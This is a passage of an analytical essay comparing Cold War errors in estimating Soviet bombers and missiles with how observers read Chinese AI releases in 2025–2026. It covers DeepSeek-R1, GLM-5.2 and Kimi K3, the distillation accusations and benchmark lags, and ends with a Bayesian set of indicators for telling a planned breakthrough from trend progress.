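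American analysts took the number of aircraft in the display as a sign that factories were already turning out Bisons in quantity, assumed production would speed up, and multiplied by the years left until 1960. This gave a forecast of as many as 800 heavy bombers by that year. In 1956 Congress voted about $900 million extra for American bombers.

That July the U-2, a new American spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The US Air Force had estimated almost 100 Bisons, but the photographs showed none. By 1960 the Soviet Union had roughly 150 heavy bombers of all types. Its leaders had cut back on bombers, apparently in favour of missiles, a decision that counting aircraft at an air show could not have revealed.

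### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It had announced its intention to launch one in 1955, and in the summer of 1957 a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs published the frequencies to listen on. American intelligence had also judged that a launch was possible that year. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* quotes President Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalling that the president had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more. Eisenhower cared less about the satellite than about what it showed of Soviet progress towards long-range missiles.

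Much of the American public took Sputnik as proof that the Soviets had overtaken the United States in science. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) describes how Eisenhower was heavily criticised for playing down the launch, as he had played down the bomber gap. The government funded new science education and student aid, and it started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

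Eisenhower's narrower reading was the better one. The Soviets had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States, tested that August, but they did not have a general lead in science. The large scientific satellite they had planned was late, so their engineers replaced it with a simple radio transmitter in a metal sphere to be sure of beating the Americans. In September 1956 a US Army rocket had come close to orbital speed, but the government had assigned the satellite to another programme. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months after Sputnik.

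The Soviet government planned the launch of Sputnik but not the shock it caused. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a short, dry report on the first day and banner headlines on the second, after its editors saw how the rest of the world had reacted. People still call some AI releases "Sputnik moments", usually meaning only that the releases frightened them.

### The missile gap

The rocket that launched Sputnik was also the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). American radar, listening posts and U-2 flights could follow its tests, but for several years they couldn't show how many of the missiles the Soviets were building or where they kept them. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about them. In February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun, and American analysts accepted this as fact. When his son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating,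 he replied that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the first three estimates below. The last comes from a later estimate published by the US State Department.

| Date of estimate | Period covered | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles possible |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers probable |
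| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| About 1964 | All first-generation deployment | 4 launchers at one base |

The first two rows also measure different things. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that analysts at first estimated how many missiles the Soviets *could* deploy, and politicians compared this with how many the United States *planned* to deploy. The Defense Department began to give probable numbers only in 1960.

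Many people contributed to the estimates. The CIA consulted 40 outside experts on missiles in 1958 and 1959, shared its evidence with other agencies and invited dissent. The dissents often followed departmental interests. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave higher figures than the Army, but all the estimates were too high.

According to the CIA's history, the analysts refused to treat a lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. That was reasonable while they could see so little of the Soviet Union. They assumed instead that Soviet strategy would be to build missiles quickly enough to exploit the vulnerability of American bomber bases, which would peak around 1961. In April 1960 a small interagency group concluded that the test centre at Tyuratam was the only operational launch site. This contradicted the official projection, but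 the projection stayed almost unchanged for another year.

Satellite photographs settled the matter. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, American analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBM bases were most likely. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the resulting estimate. It attributes the low number to a Soviet decision in about 1958 to build only a few of the first missile, which was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and concentrate on a smaller successor. The US Air Force still disagreed and put the number at about 50.

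The United States had never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union, yet it went on to build 1,000 of a new type, the Minuteman. The programme had grown during the missile-gap scare, and President Kennedy kept expanding it after the scare was over.

### When the forecasts were too low

In the decade after these cases, US forecasts tended to underestimate Soviet forces. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, which US defence secretaries had published from 1962 onward, with what the Soviets later deployed. The low end of the forecast range never exceeded the actual number, and the high end exceeded it only nine times.

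In 1965 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said he saw no sign of the Soviets trying to build a strategic nuclear force as large as America's. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBM launchers in 1967. The Soviet Union passed that number within about three years and had about 1,500 by 1972.

Wohlstetter used these results against the popular theory that American overestimates drove the arms race. They are strong evidence against a constant tendency to exaggerate, but weaker than 51 independent mistakes would be, because most of the forecasts concerned the same Soviet build-up. A forecaster who wrongly expected it to level off would have been wrong year after year. American officials also overestimated Soviet missile defences during the same decade. Forecasters who remembered the missile gap, when they had wrongly assumed a Soviet crash programme, may have overcorrected by assuming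 a pause that didn't happen.

### Whether fear drove the rivalry

How to judge these errors depends partly on whether the Cold War was a security dilemma, in which case each exaggerated forecast made the dilemma worse. But if the Soviet Union wanted to expand, some American overbuilding may have been reasonable as a way to deter it.

Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the theory of the security dilemma, came to believe that the dilemma did not cause the Cold War. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) attributes the conflict largely to a clash between two social systems, each of which saw the other's existence as a threat. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that this conclusion stunned him. Other historians give fear more weight. Melvyn Leffler, for example, stressed how much American leaders' pursuit of security threatened the Soviets.

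A rivalry that begins in a real conflict of aims can still contain spirals. For example, the United States was mistaken to react as it did to a Soviet bomber fleet that did not exist, whatever Stalin's successors wanted in Europe.

### What a few famous cases can show

Historians did not choose these cases at random. Suppose governments made 100 forecasts of rivals' weapons, of which 50 were about right, 25 were too high and 25 were too low. Suppose also that historians wrote about 60% of the overestimates, because they make good stories about panic, but only 20% of the underestimates and 5% of the accurate forecasts. Two thirds of the cases in their books would then be overestimates, and a reader who took the books as a fair sample would think governments were far more alarmist than they were.

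Few people remember the forecasts that were accurate. American intelligence had badly overestimated the Soviet ICBM force before September 1961, when a new estimate cut it to 10–25 launchers. But its June estimate of launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe, was roughly right. The September estimate counted 250–300 of them, essentially the same number as in June, and new photographs strongly supported that figure.

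Outcomes are also an imperfect test of judgement. Jervis points out that if an event judged 90% likely doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the estimate wrong. People can also be right for poor reasons. Soon after Hitler took power, the British official Robert Vansittart predicted that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the existing order. He explained that he simply "knew the Germans better" than the military did. It isn't clear that he had more evidence than those who disagreed with him. Flyorov deserves more credit, because anyone could follow his reasoning and check the journals.

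The cases are more useful for showing how errors arise than how often they occur. In 1909 and again in the 1950s, observers saw real contracts, aircraft and rocket tests but projected them forward wrongly, because they knew more about what the rival's factories could produce than about its bottlenecks and choices. Jervis suggests that governments tend to blame such surprises on misjudged motives when they may have misjudged the other side's situation. The Admiralty's mistake fits this well, since knowing about late armour and idle shipyards would have helped it more than knowing about the Kaiser's ambitions.

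### How AI differs

Private companies build and sell most advanced AI, whereas the Soviet bomb and missile programmes belonged to a state, so ordinary business reasons should explain more of what observers see in AI. Such reasons mattered even in 1909, when shipyards that needed work set off a crisis between two governments. But products sold for profit can still have military uses, as Krupp's guns did.

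AI companies also release many of their models, so an analyst can test a rival's model herself on the day it comes out. This is the equivalent of American analysts in 1959 firing a Soviet missile themselves, which would have taught them a great deal. Testing a model tells her about its performance, which the Americans already understood fairly well for missiles from Soviet tests. It tells her less about how many better models the developer has kept back. The closest question for the Americans was how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, and they got it wrong. They later settled it with satellite photographs of launch sites, but a photograph of a data centre can't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

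Imitation is also much faster in AI. Germany needed three years to build a battleship, and the Soviet Union needed four to test a bomb after setting up Beria's committee. AI developers can match a rival's advance within months, and in November 2026 two of them published proofs of the same theorem on the same day. A lead that disappears in months is a weaker reason for drastic action, but observers also have less time to correct a mistake. The Americans took almost four years to replace the forecast of 500 missiles with the estimate of 10–25 launchers, and an AI developer would release several generations of models in that time.

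## How rivals read the AI advances of 2025 and 2026

Three Chinese AI releases surprised American observers: DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within days of each release, investors, politicians and competitors offered explanations ranging from ordinary progress to state-backed theft. Later tests have settled some disputes about capability but few about motive.

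### DeepSeek-R1

R1 was a reasoning model of the kind OpenAI had introduced with o1, and DeepSeek let anyone download it for free. Many investors had assumed leading models would keep needing huge numbers of expensive chips. When R1 made them doubt this, the chip company Nvidia briefly lost 17% of its value and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% in a day, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

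R1 also surprised officials. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI had privately told members of the National Security Council and the Energy Department that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 came out less than seven weeks after the finished version of OpenAI's o1 and roughly matched it on several tests. By that measure OpenAI's estimate was far too generous, but it was nearly right if one counts from the o1 preview, which came about four months before R1.

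In an essay that January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called DeepSeek-V3, the base model underneath R1, an expected point on a falling cost curve. He estimated that the cost of a given capability fell about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the leading American models by roughly another factor of two. A model that cost an eighth as much as year-old American ones would therefore be normal. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving. Amodei was a competitor, and he used the same essay to argue for tighter export controls on chips, so an observer can see a gain as part of a trend and still want to act on it.

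A committee of the US House of Representatives attributed DeepSeek's advance to a deliberate plan and to theft. In April 2025 it described DeepSeek as the Chinese Communist Party's latest tool for spying, stealing and getting around export controls. It also said DeepSeek was highly likely to have unlawfully distilled American models.

Later comparisons support Amodei's view of V3. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, to find the first closed model that had matched each leading open-weight one. V3 was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap on the chart. R1 was more impressive, scoring only about two points below the frontier line on the ECI. SemiAnalysis found that open models started the reasoning era 12.1 points behind closed ones on its chosen tests, down from 35.8 at the start of the previous era. DeepSeek's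 costs could therefore be on trend even though it had copied or rediscovered OpenAI's reasoning method unusually quickly.

The evidence for state design is weaker. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025, but he cites no evidence for what the Chinese government knew. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, describes Chinese AI as many firms competing to survive, though he accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. If he is right about DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese government could have exploited the model afterwards without having planned it.

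Prejudice may have added to the shock. Sinica, a podcast network about China, pointed to a lingering stereotype of Chinese people as copycats. An observer who believed this stereotype would be astonished by an original Chinese advance and then too quick to attribute it to theft.

Markets soon recovered. Later in 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evaluation weakened the claim that DeepSeek had overtaken the United States, but it couldn't show how DeepSeek had built R1.

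### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Beijing company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026. It ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index, ahead of Google's best model. CAISI (2026) judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the American frontier. Earlier in 2026, Hindustan Times reports, Chinese developers had been pessimistic about outclassing American models before 2030.

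Stock markets hardly moved this time, but intelligence officials were more worried. They told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that China and Japan had come closer more quickly than their agencies had expected.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called GLM-5.2 another "DeepSeek moment", which it compared to a "Sputnik moment". It credited better engineering under American sanctions. One of Zhipu's techniques cut the computation per token by a factor of about 2.9 on very long texts. But Chinese models often use far more tokens to reach an answer. In one study that Hindustan Times describes, a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as its OpenAI rival for much the same result, and GLM-5.2 cost more than its American competitors on a software engineering test. Sanctions may have pushed Chinese laboratories towards efficiency without making their models cheaper to use overall.

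The bigger shock came on 16 July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The model immediately topped a ranking for front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the commanding American lead was gone. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead thought people were overreacting, as they had to DeepSeek, according to AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026).

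Moorhead's view fits the general capability scores better. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K2.6, has an ECI score of 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates K3's score at 155.5 from early test results, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That is a gain of about 3.9 points in the 87 days between the two releases. The frontier normally rises by 3.3 points in that time, so by this measure K3 was barely a capability jump.

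Moonshot had certainly planned K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and somebody at the company had to decide to pay for that.

Some observers also thought the state was behind the date of K3's announcement. President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai the next day, and AP thought this was probably no coincidence. But K3 was also the last of four major launches in eight days, after those of the American companies SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Meta (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). A start-up has commercial reasons to announce a model just before a big national conference and soon after its rivals' launches. Even if officials chose the date, that would be evidence about the model's publicity rather than its development, since Moonshot must have started training it long before.

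Two weeks later, DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance all announced new products on the same day. Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, also said the timing was no coincidence, but for a different reason. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) quotes him attributing the advances to years of accumulated work, a huge domestic market and national programmes that help companies adopt AI. His account combines an accumulated trend with some government planning and involves no secret programme. It appeared in Global Times, which has an obvious interest in presenting Chinese gains as earned.

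### How far behind the Chinese models were

Observers could disagree so widely partly because each model's lag depended on the test:

| Chinese model | Shortest estimate of its lag | Longest estimate of its lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (Artificial Analysis' index) | 8 months (CAISI's tests) |
| GLM-5.2 | Under 2 months (a new test of office work) | 12 months (SimpleBench) |
| Kimi K3 | None (front-end coding) | Over 7 months (FrontierMath) |

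SimpleBench tests common sense with trick questions, and FrontierMath consists of very hard math problems. Moonshot had published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, but scaling01 noticed that they included no cybersecurity tests and hardly any serious math.

The size of the lag also depends on how it is defined. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability, from a forward-looking gap, how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. On the ECI, K3 matched American models that were 4.4 to 5.3 months older. But scaling01's trend line for Chinese models doesn't reach the score of Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

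Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that, before GLM-5.2, Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He suspects that Chinese laboratories, perhaps without meaning to, train their models towards the public tests. GLM-5.2 partly fitted the pattern, since it was about seven months behind on WeirdML. But it beat the two-month-old GPT-5.5 on the office-work test, which Zhipu can't have trained it for because Artificial Analysis released the test six days after the model.

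Experts disagreed about whether the gap was widening. CAISI concluded in the spring of 2026 that it was, but The Decoder pointed out that independent measurements showed it holding steady, and suspected CAISI of a political agenda. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months for recent open models (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as effectively closed, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*.

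Epoch AI's longer record makes each release look less dramatic. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. K3's lag of about five months was short but not unprecedented. An official who expected the average lag to stay at seven months should also have expected a few releases with lags as short as K3's.

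### The distillation charges

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, and in September it reported similar activity on a larger scale. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why American AI models are ahead again"), explains why such exchanges are valuable. When a strong model fixes a fault in a large program, the finished code is often less useful for training than the record of how the model searched the program, ran tests and corrected its mistakes. A company with few chips can buy thousands of these records for much less than developing a model that could produce them would cost.

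The number of exchanges was large enough to matter. When DeepSeek published R1, it reported that training much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, had greatly improved their reasoning. Anthropic reported 20 times as many exchanges, though its total covers three companies and includes an unknown number that were useless.

Beijing called such accusations "groundless", and its Commerce Ministry said American threats of investigations and sanctions had no factual or legal basis. The companies haven't publicly confirmed the details, as 祁 notes, so outsiders can't tell how much distillation contributed to any one model. By autumn Beijing had a second argument, which would work even if the accusations were true. It said a ban on distillation would itself be an unfair trade practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's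 Version of It*.

Graylin replies that nearly every laboratory distils its own and its competitors' models, and that Chinese researchers now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. Those papers show that China has the talent to make original advances, but they aren't evidence about what a particular company did with 24,000 accounts.

scaling01 looked for a date when distillation might have begun to help. Since about August to October 2025, the leading Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index, despite having less compute. But scaling01 didn't trust this as evidence, because catching up is easier than leading, the index favours skills that developers can practise for, and the comparison singled out the two fastest Chinese laboratories.

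Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 37 days before K3, and US government restrictions kept it off the market from 12 June to 1 July. Moonshot would have had fewer than three weeks of public access to Fable before K3's release, which suggests there was too little time for Fable to account for most of K3's ability. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

Another clue is that K3 was uneven. The Decoder reports that it was far behind leading American models at writing exploits, and suggests that distillation may be the reason. American companies restrict what their models reveal about hacking, so a model trained on their answers might be weak there. But Moonshot might also have given hacking little attention. CAISI's estimate of K3's cyber skills was also less certain than its estimates for other models, because it relied on a single test with 41 tasks.

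The charges shaped the American response anyway. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, one participant argued that since the United States couldn't fully stop distillation, it should cut Chinese companies off from American computing power. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Many of the other signatories use or publish such models, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them.

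### From 57 points to 47

In July, K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, three points below the leader. In December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored only 47, the highest of any Chinese model, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. 祁 writes that no Chinese model remained in the top ten. Someone who saw only those two rankings might think that Chinese AI had got worse or that the Americans had made an enormous leap.

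Most of the change came from the index. Artificial Analysis redesigned it at the end of October, and IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* gives the gap between the leader and the best open model just before and after:

| Date and version | Leader | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, old index | – | – | 3 |
| October, new index | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| December, new index | 65 | 47 | 18 |

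The gap widened by 15 points. Nine of those came from the redesign, which changed the tests but not the models. The other six came later, as Anthropic released a stronger model and Kimi's score rose by one point. This split is approximate because a point on the old index isn't worth the same as a point on the new one.

The new index puts 60% of its weight on private questions or hidden answers, which helps models that had trained towards public tests the least. But it also contains harder tasks and more long, independent work, so the private questions can't explain all of the new 12-point gap between Kimi and the leader. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult academic questions, as a test that isn't private. It carries a tenth of the weight, and Kimi scored 37% on it while the leader scored 68%, so it accounts for about three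 of the 12 points.

祁 thinks the redesign was reasonable, because a model's core ability is now more about finishing difficult work, such as complex coding and long independent tasks, than answering factual questions. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat every other model on one of the new tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures work on a computer's command line. The redesign probably revealed a gap that the old index didn't show. The six points since October are better evidence that the Americans were moving ahead again, but those points came from a few releases within about five weeks and might shrink when the next Chinese flagship model is released.

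### The view from China

Chinese observers have to judge American jumps with similarly poor information. 祁 attributes the renewed American lead partly to tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, and partly to AI helping to build its successors. If AI is helping a lot, he argues, China's steady lag of a few months could turn into a permanent difference in speed. He admits there isn't yet enough evidence that this has happened.

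Some Chinese AI leaders have suspected that American companies keep stronger systems to themselves, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. They were right about at least one company, since METR found three recent unreleased models at Anthropic in 2026. Some Americans suspect the same of China. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have excellent private models. Nobody has produced comparable evidence for this, but no outside evaluator has had similar access to a Chinese laboratory.

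The American access restrictions of June 2026 gave Chinese companies a grievance they could use in marketing. The Trump administration barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie promised "radical openness" and warned that foreign blockades could take AI away from users at any moment. Zhipu could have chosen the release date in response to the ban, but it can't have trained the model overnight. From abroad, the ban and the shutdown could easily look like a single American policy, although the government had forced Anthropic to act.

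Chinese commentators also doubted the motives behind American calls for caution. When Amodei proposed in September that developers slow down, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy, told the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. An American might therefore mistake Chinese rejection of Amodei's plan for a lack of concern about safety.

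Some researchers were much angrier. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek employee, wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. He expected AI to take over his own speciality within a year, but kept working because other companies would continue even if he stopped. Online comments were overwhelmingly supportive. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it, so outsiders shouldn't treat it as company policy.

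These comments are mostly about Anthropic's power and intentions, and much less about how Chinese officials judged Mythos's abilities. Any intelligence assessment would be secret. Graylin, writing for an American institution, argued that Mythos's lead in hacking was temporary because GPT-5.5 was already as good. Epoch AI's later analysis put Mythos about four months further ahead of trend than GPT-5.5, which is evidence against the two being equal. The lead could still be temporary, since four months is a short time even in AI.

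### How large a lead is enough

Amodei argued that the United States could slow its AI development only by as much as its lead over China, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. She reported in a December 2026 article that nobody had a clear answer, and concluded that the lead Washington thinks it needs depends more on perceived threats than on benchmarks.

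Qian's evidence is that people keep describing China as catching up or winning, although tests have consistently put its models months behind. When the scores look reassuring, these people point to other Chinese advantages. Qian examines six of them: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks people often mistake government ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few striking examples for the general pattern.

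Qian argues that neither China's electricity supply nor its returning researchers would let it overtake the United States during a short American slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and a laboratory without advanced chips can't turn spare power into a better model. Prominent researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any slowdown.

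Perceptions of secret Chinese models could decide whether the United States pauses AI development, even if the benchmarks are the same. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and considers a three-month pause. If officials think the measured lead might be wrong by three months, they would still expect to finish at least a month ahead. If they then add six months for secret Chinese models, they would want a 12-month lead before pausing.

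Officials have reasons to want some margin. OpenAI's estimate before R1 and the intelligence agencies' expectations before GLM-5.2 both seem to have been too optimistic, and public tests can't detect a model that a company keeps secret. But public results can also understate the American lead, because Chinese models have generally done worse on private tests than on public ones, and American companies have unreleased models too. An official who allows only for hidden Chinese strengths will ask for too large a lead.

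Graylin's objection to relying on benchmarks is harder to answer, because armies can't use a model the day it comes out. He writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve one for its most sensitive work, while Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. He cites reports that American planners recently used a 20-month-old version of Claude for operations against Iran. If approval takes a year, a seven-month lead in the laboratory may give the US military no lead, and faster approval might help it more than a wider gap on the ECI.

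## Evidence that separates a planned breakthrough from expected progress

People disagreed about DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 partly because much of the evidence they cited fit several explanations equally well. An analyst trying to find out whether a jump came from an accumulated trend, a chance discovery, a planned push or copying needs evidence that is much more likely under one of these explanations than under the others.

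### What the jump shows by itself

Bayes' rule works for four explanations as well as for two. The analyst multiplies the probability she gave each explanation before the jump by the chance of seeing such a jump if that explanation is true. She then divides each product by the sum of all four. The explanations have to exclude each other, so each one here stands for the main cause, without which the gain would not have arrived by that date. The numbers are only illustrative:

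| Main cause | Probability before the jump | Chance of a jump this large | Product | Probability after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated trend | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Chance discovery | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Planned push | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Copying | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

A jump this large is five times as likely after a planned push as it is on trend. But before considering the size of the jump, the trend was seven times as likely as a planned push, so it is still the most likely single explanation. Its probability has fallen below 50%, however, because the other three explanations now total 63%.

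The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. An analyst who began with 0.40 for the trend and 0.20 for each of the others would end with 0.14 for the trend and 0.36 for a planned push. One reason to start with a high probability for the trend is that all four models that set ECI records between February and June 2026 scored within the ranges predicted from the earlier trend.

The analyst should also check that the evaluator tested the old and new models in the same way. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the institute let the models use at least 30 million tokens. If an evaluator raises the token limit between two releases, the second model can seem much more capable even though the first might have done as well with the same limit.

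### What the developer did beforehand

A planned push usually requires an unusual build-up of computing capacity before the jump. If the jump continues a trend, capacity should have grown at the developer's normal rate, while a chance discovery or copying may need no extra chips at all. Normal growth is already very fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months. A developer that doubled its capacity in nine months has only kept up with the market, so the analyst should look for growth that is unusual compared with the developer's past and its competitors.

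An analyst needs to know who is using a country's new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-funded laboratories, including those inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Most of a country's new chips may therefore not be used for its leading models.

A push can also succeed without a visible build-up of computing power. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek's developers credited R1 partly to better algorithms. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of the computing power used to train a model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on other methods, including distillation and training on AI-written text, which regulators' estimates often leave out. A developer can hide a build-up by renting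 from several cloud companies, or exaggerate one by announcing data centres that it may never build.

Changes in publication and hiring are harder to interpret. Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred a secret bomb project from missing physics papers, but AI companies routinely keep many of their methods secret. Stronger evidence would be a team that suddenly stopped publishing on its usual subject while its company hired more specialists in that subject. Even then, the company might only be protecting a promising product. The hiring dates matter too, because a company may hire specialists to exploit a lucky discovery it has already made.

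A developer's own forecast can almost rule out chance if it specified the gain and the date. But it does little to distinguish a planned push from the trend, since anyone can extend a trend line. OpenAI, for example, wrote in November 2026 that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If those advances come, rivals will have less reason to suspect a secret programme. However, "conceivably" gives no probability, so the forecast can hardly turn out wrong. A forecast of a 60% chance that the company would reach a loss of 0.70 by June would be much easier to judge.

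The analyst should also ask which of the developer's past statements were accurate. In *Individual Reasoning*, Spellman (2011) compares two informants. The first is right about 9 of 10 easy facts and 5 of 10 important, hard-to-uncover ones, or 70% overall. The second is right about 87 of 100 easy facts but only 1 of 10 important ones, or 80% overall. In a similar experiment, unwary participants thought the second kind of informant was more reliable. A developer could likewise build trust with many accurate statements about routine releases and then mislead its rivals about its best model.

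It also matters who knew about the project before the release, and when. If officials approved funding before training began, that is good evidence of a planned push with state involvement. If they heard about the model a week before its release, they may only have helped publicize it. Officials can also know about an ordinary project because the developer needs electricity for a data centre.

### What the model and its successors show

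More compute and better general training methods tend to improve many skills at once, so a gain from an accumulated trend should be broad. A narrow gain may come from a planned push for one skill, but it can also come from a lucky discovery about one kind of data. Copying another model can leave gaps where that model refuses to answer, which is one possible reason Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits.

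A narrow gain may also reflect what the whole industry was working on, which may be why Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML. The breadth of a gain is therefore weak evidence of whether it was planned.

A model trained on another model's answers may call itself by the other model's name, repeat its odd mistakes or refuse requests in the same words. This is fairly strong evidence of copying when the habits are rare and match one particular version. But the web is full of AI-written text, so a developer can pick up such habits by accident. A careful copier can also remove them, so their absence proves little. Account records are better evidence, but the company that holds them is usually a competitor with a reason to complain.

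If several rivals match a gain within weeks, they must have been working on it already, which favours the trend explanation. Matching it six months later is weaker evidence because they could have learned from the first model. It also helps to compare the delay with the usual one. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was 6–7 months behind closed models. A gain that open-weight developers still couldn't match after two years would need a special explanation. Rivals may also have already matched a gain in models they haven't released.

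Later releases can show whether the developer's progress has permanently sped up. One lucky discovery or one very large purchase should usually raise capability once, while a sustained push can keep increasing the rate of progress. Copying another model should help less once the developer has nearly caught up with it. But faster progress can also be temporary. In a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, one commenter suggested that developers were rapidly raising the compute they used for reinforcement learning to the level they used for pretraining, and that the extra growth would end once the two were equal, having moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

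### The indicators compared

The percentages below are illustrative estimates of how often an analyst would see each sign under each explanation. An asterisk marks direct signs of planning, which would look much the same whether the plan was commercial or hostile.

| Observation | Trend | Chance | Planned push | Copying | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity grew unusually fast beforehand* | 20% | 20% | 60% | 15% | The chips may serve customers |
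| A team stopped publishing while its company hired specialists* | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% | Ordinary trade secrecy looks similar |
| The developer published a dated forecast of the gain* | 40% | 2% | 40% | 15% | People forget the forecasts that failed |
| Officials knew of the project before training began* | 20% | 5% | 50% | 15% | They may only have discussed electricity |
| The gain is confined to one field | 15% | 30% | 40% | 30% | The tests may miss other skills |
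| The model repeats another model's odd mistakes | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | Both may have learned from the same web pages |
| Several rivals match the gain within three months | 70% | 20% | 30% | 50% | They may have copied it |
| The next three models pull further above the old trend | 5% | 15% | 40% | 5% | AI-assisted research can have the same effect |

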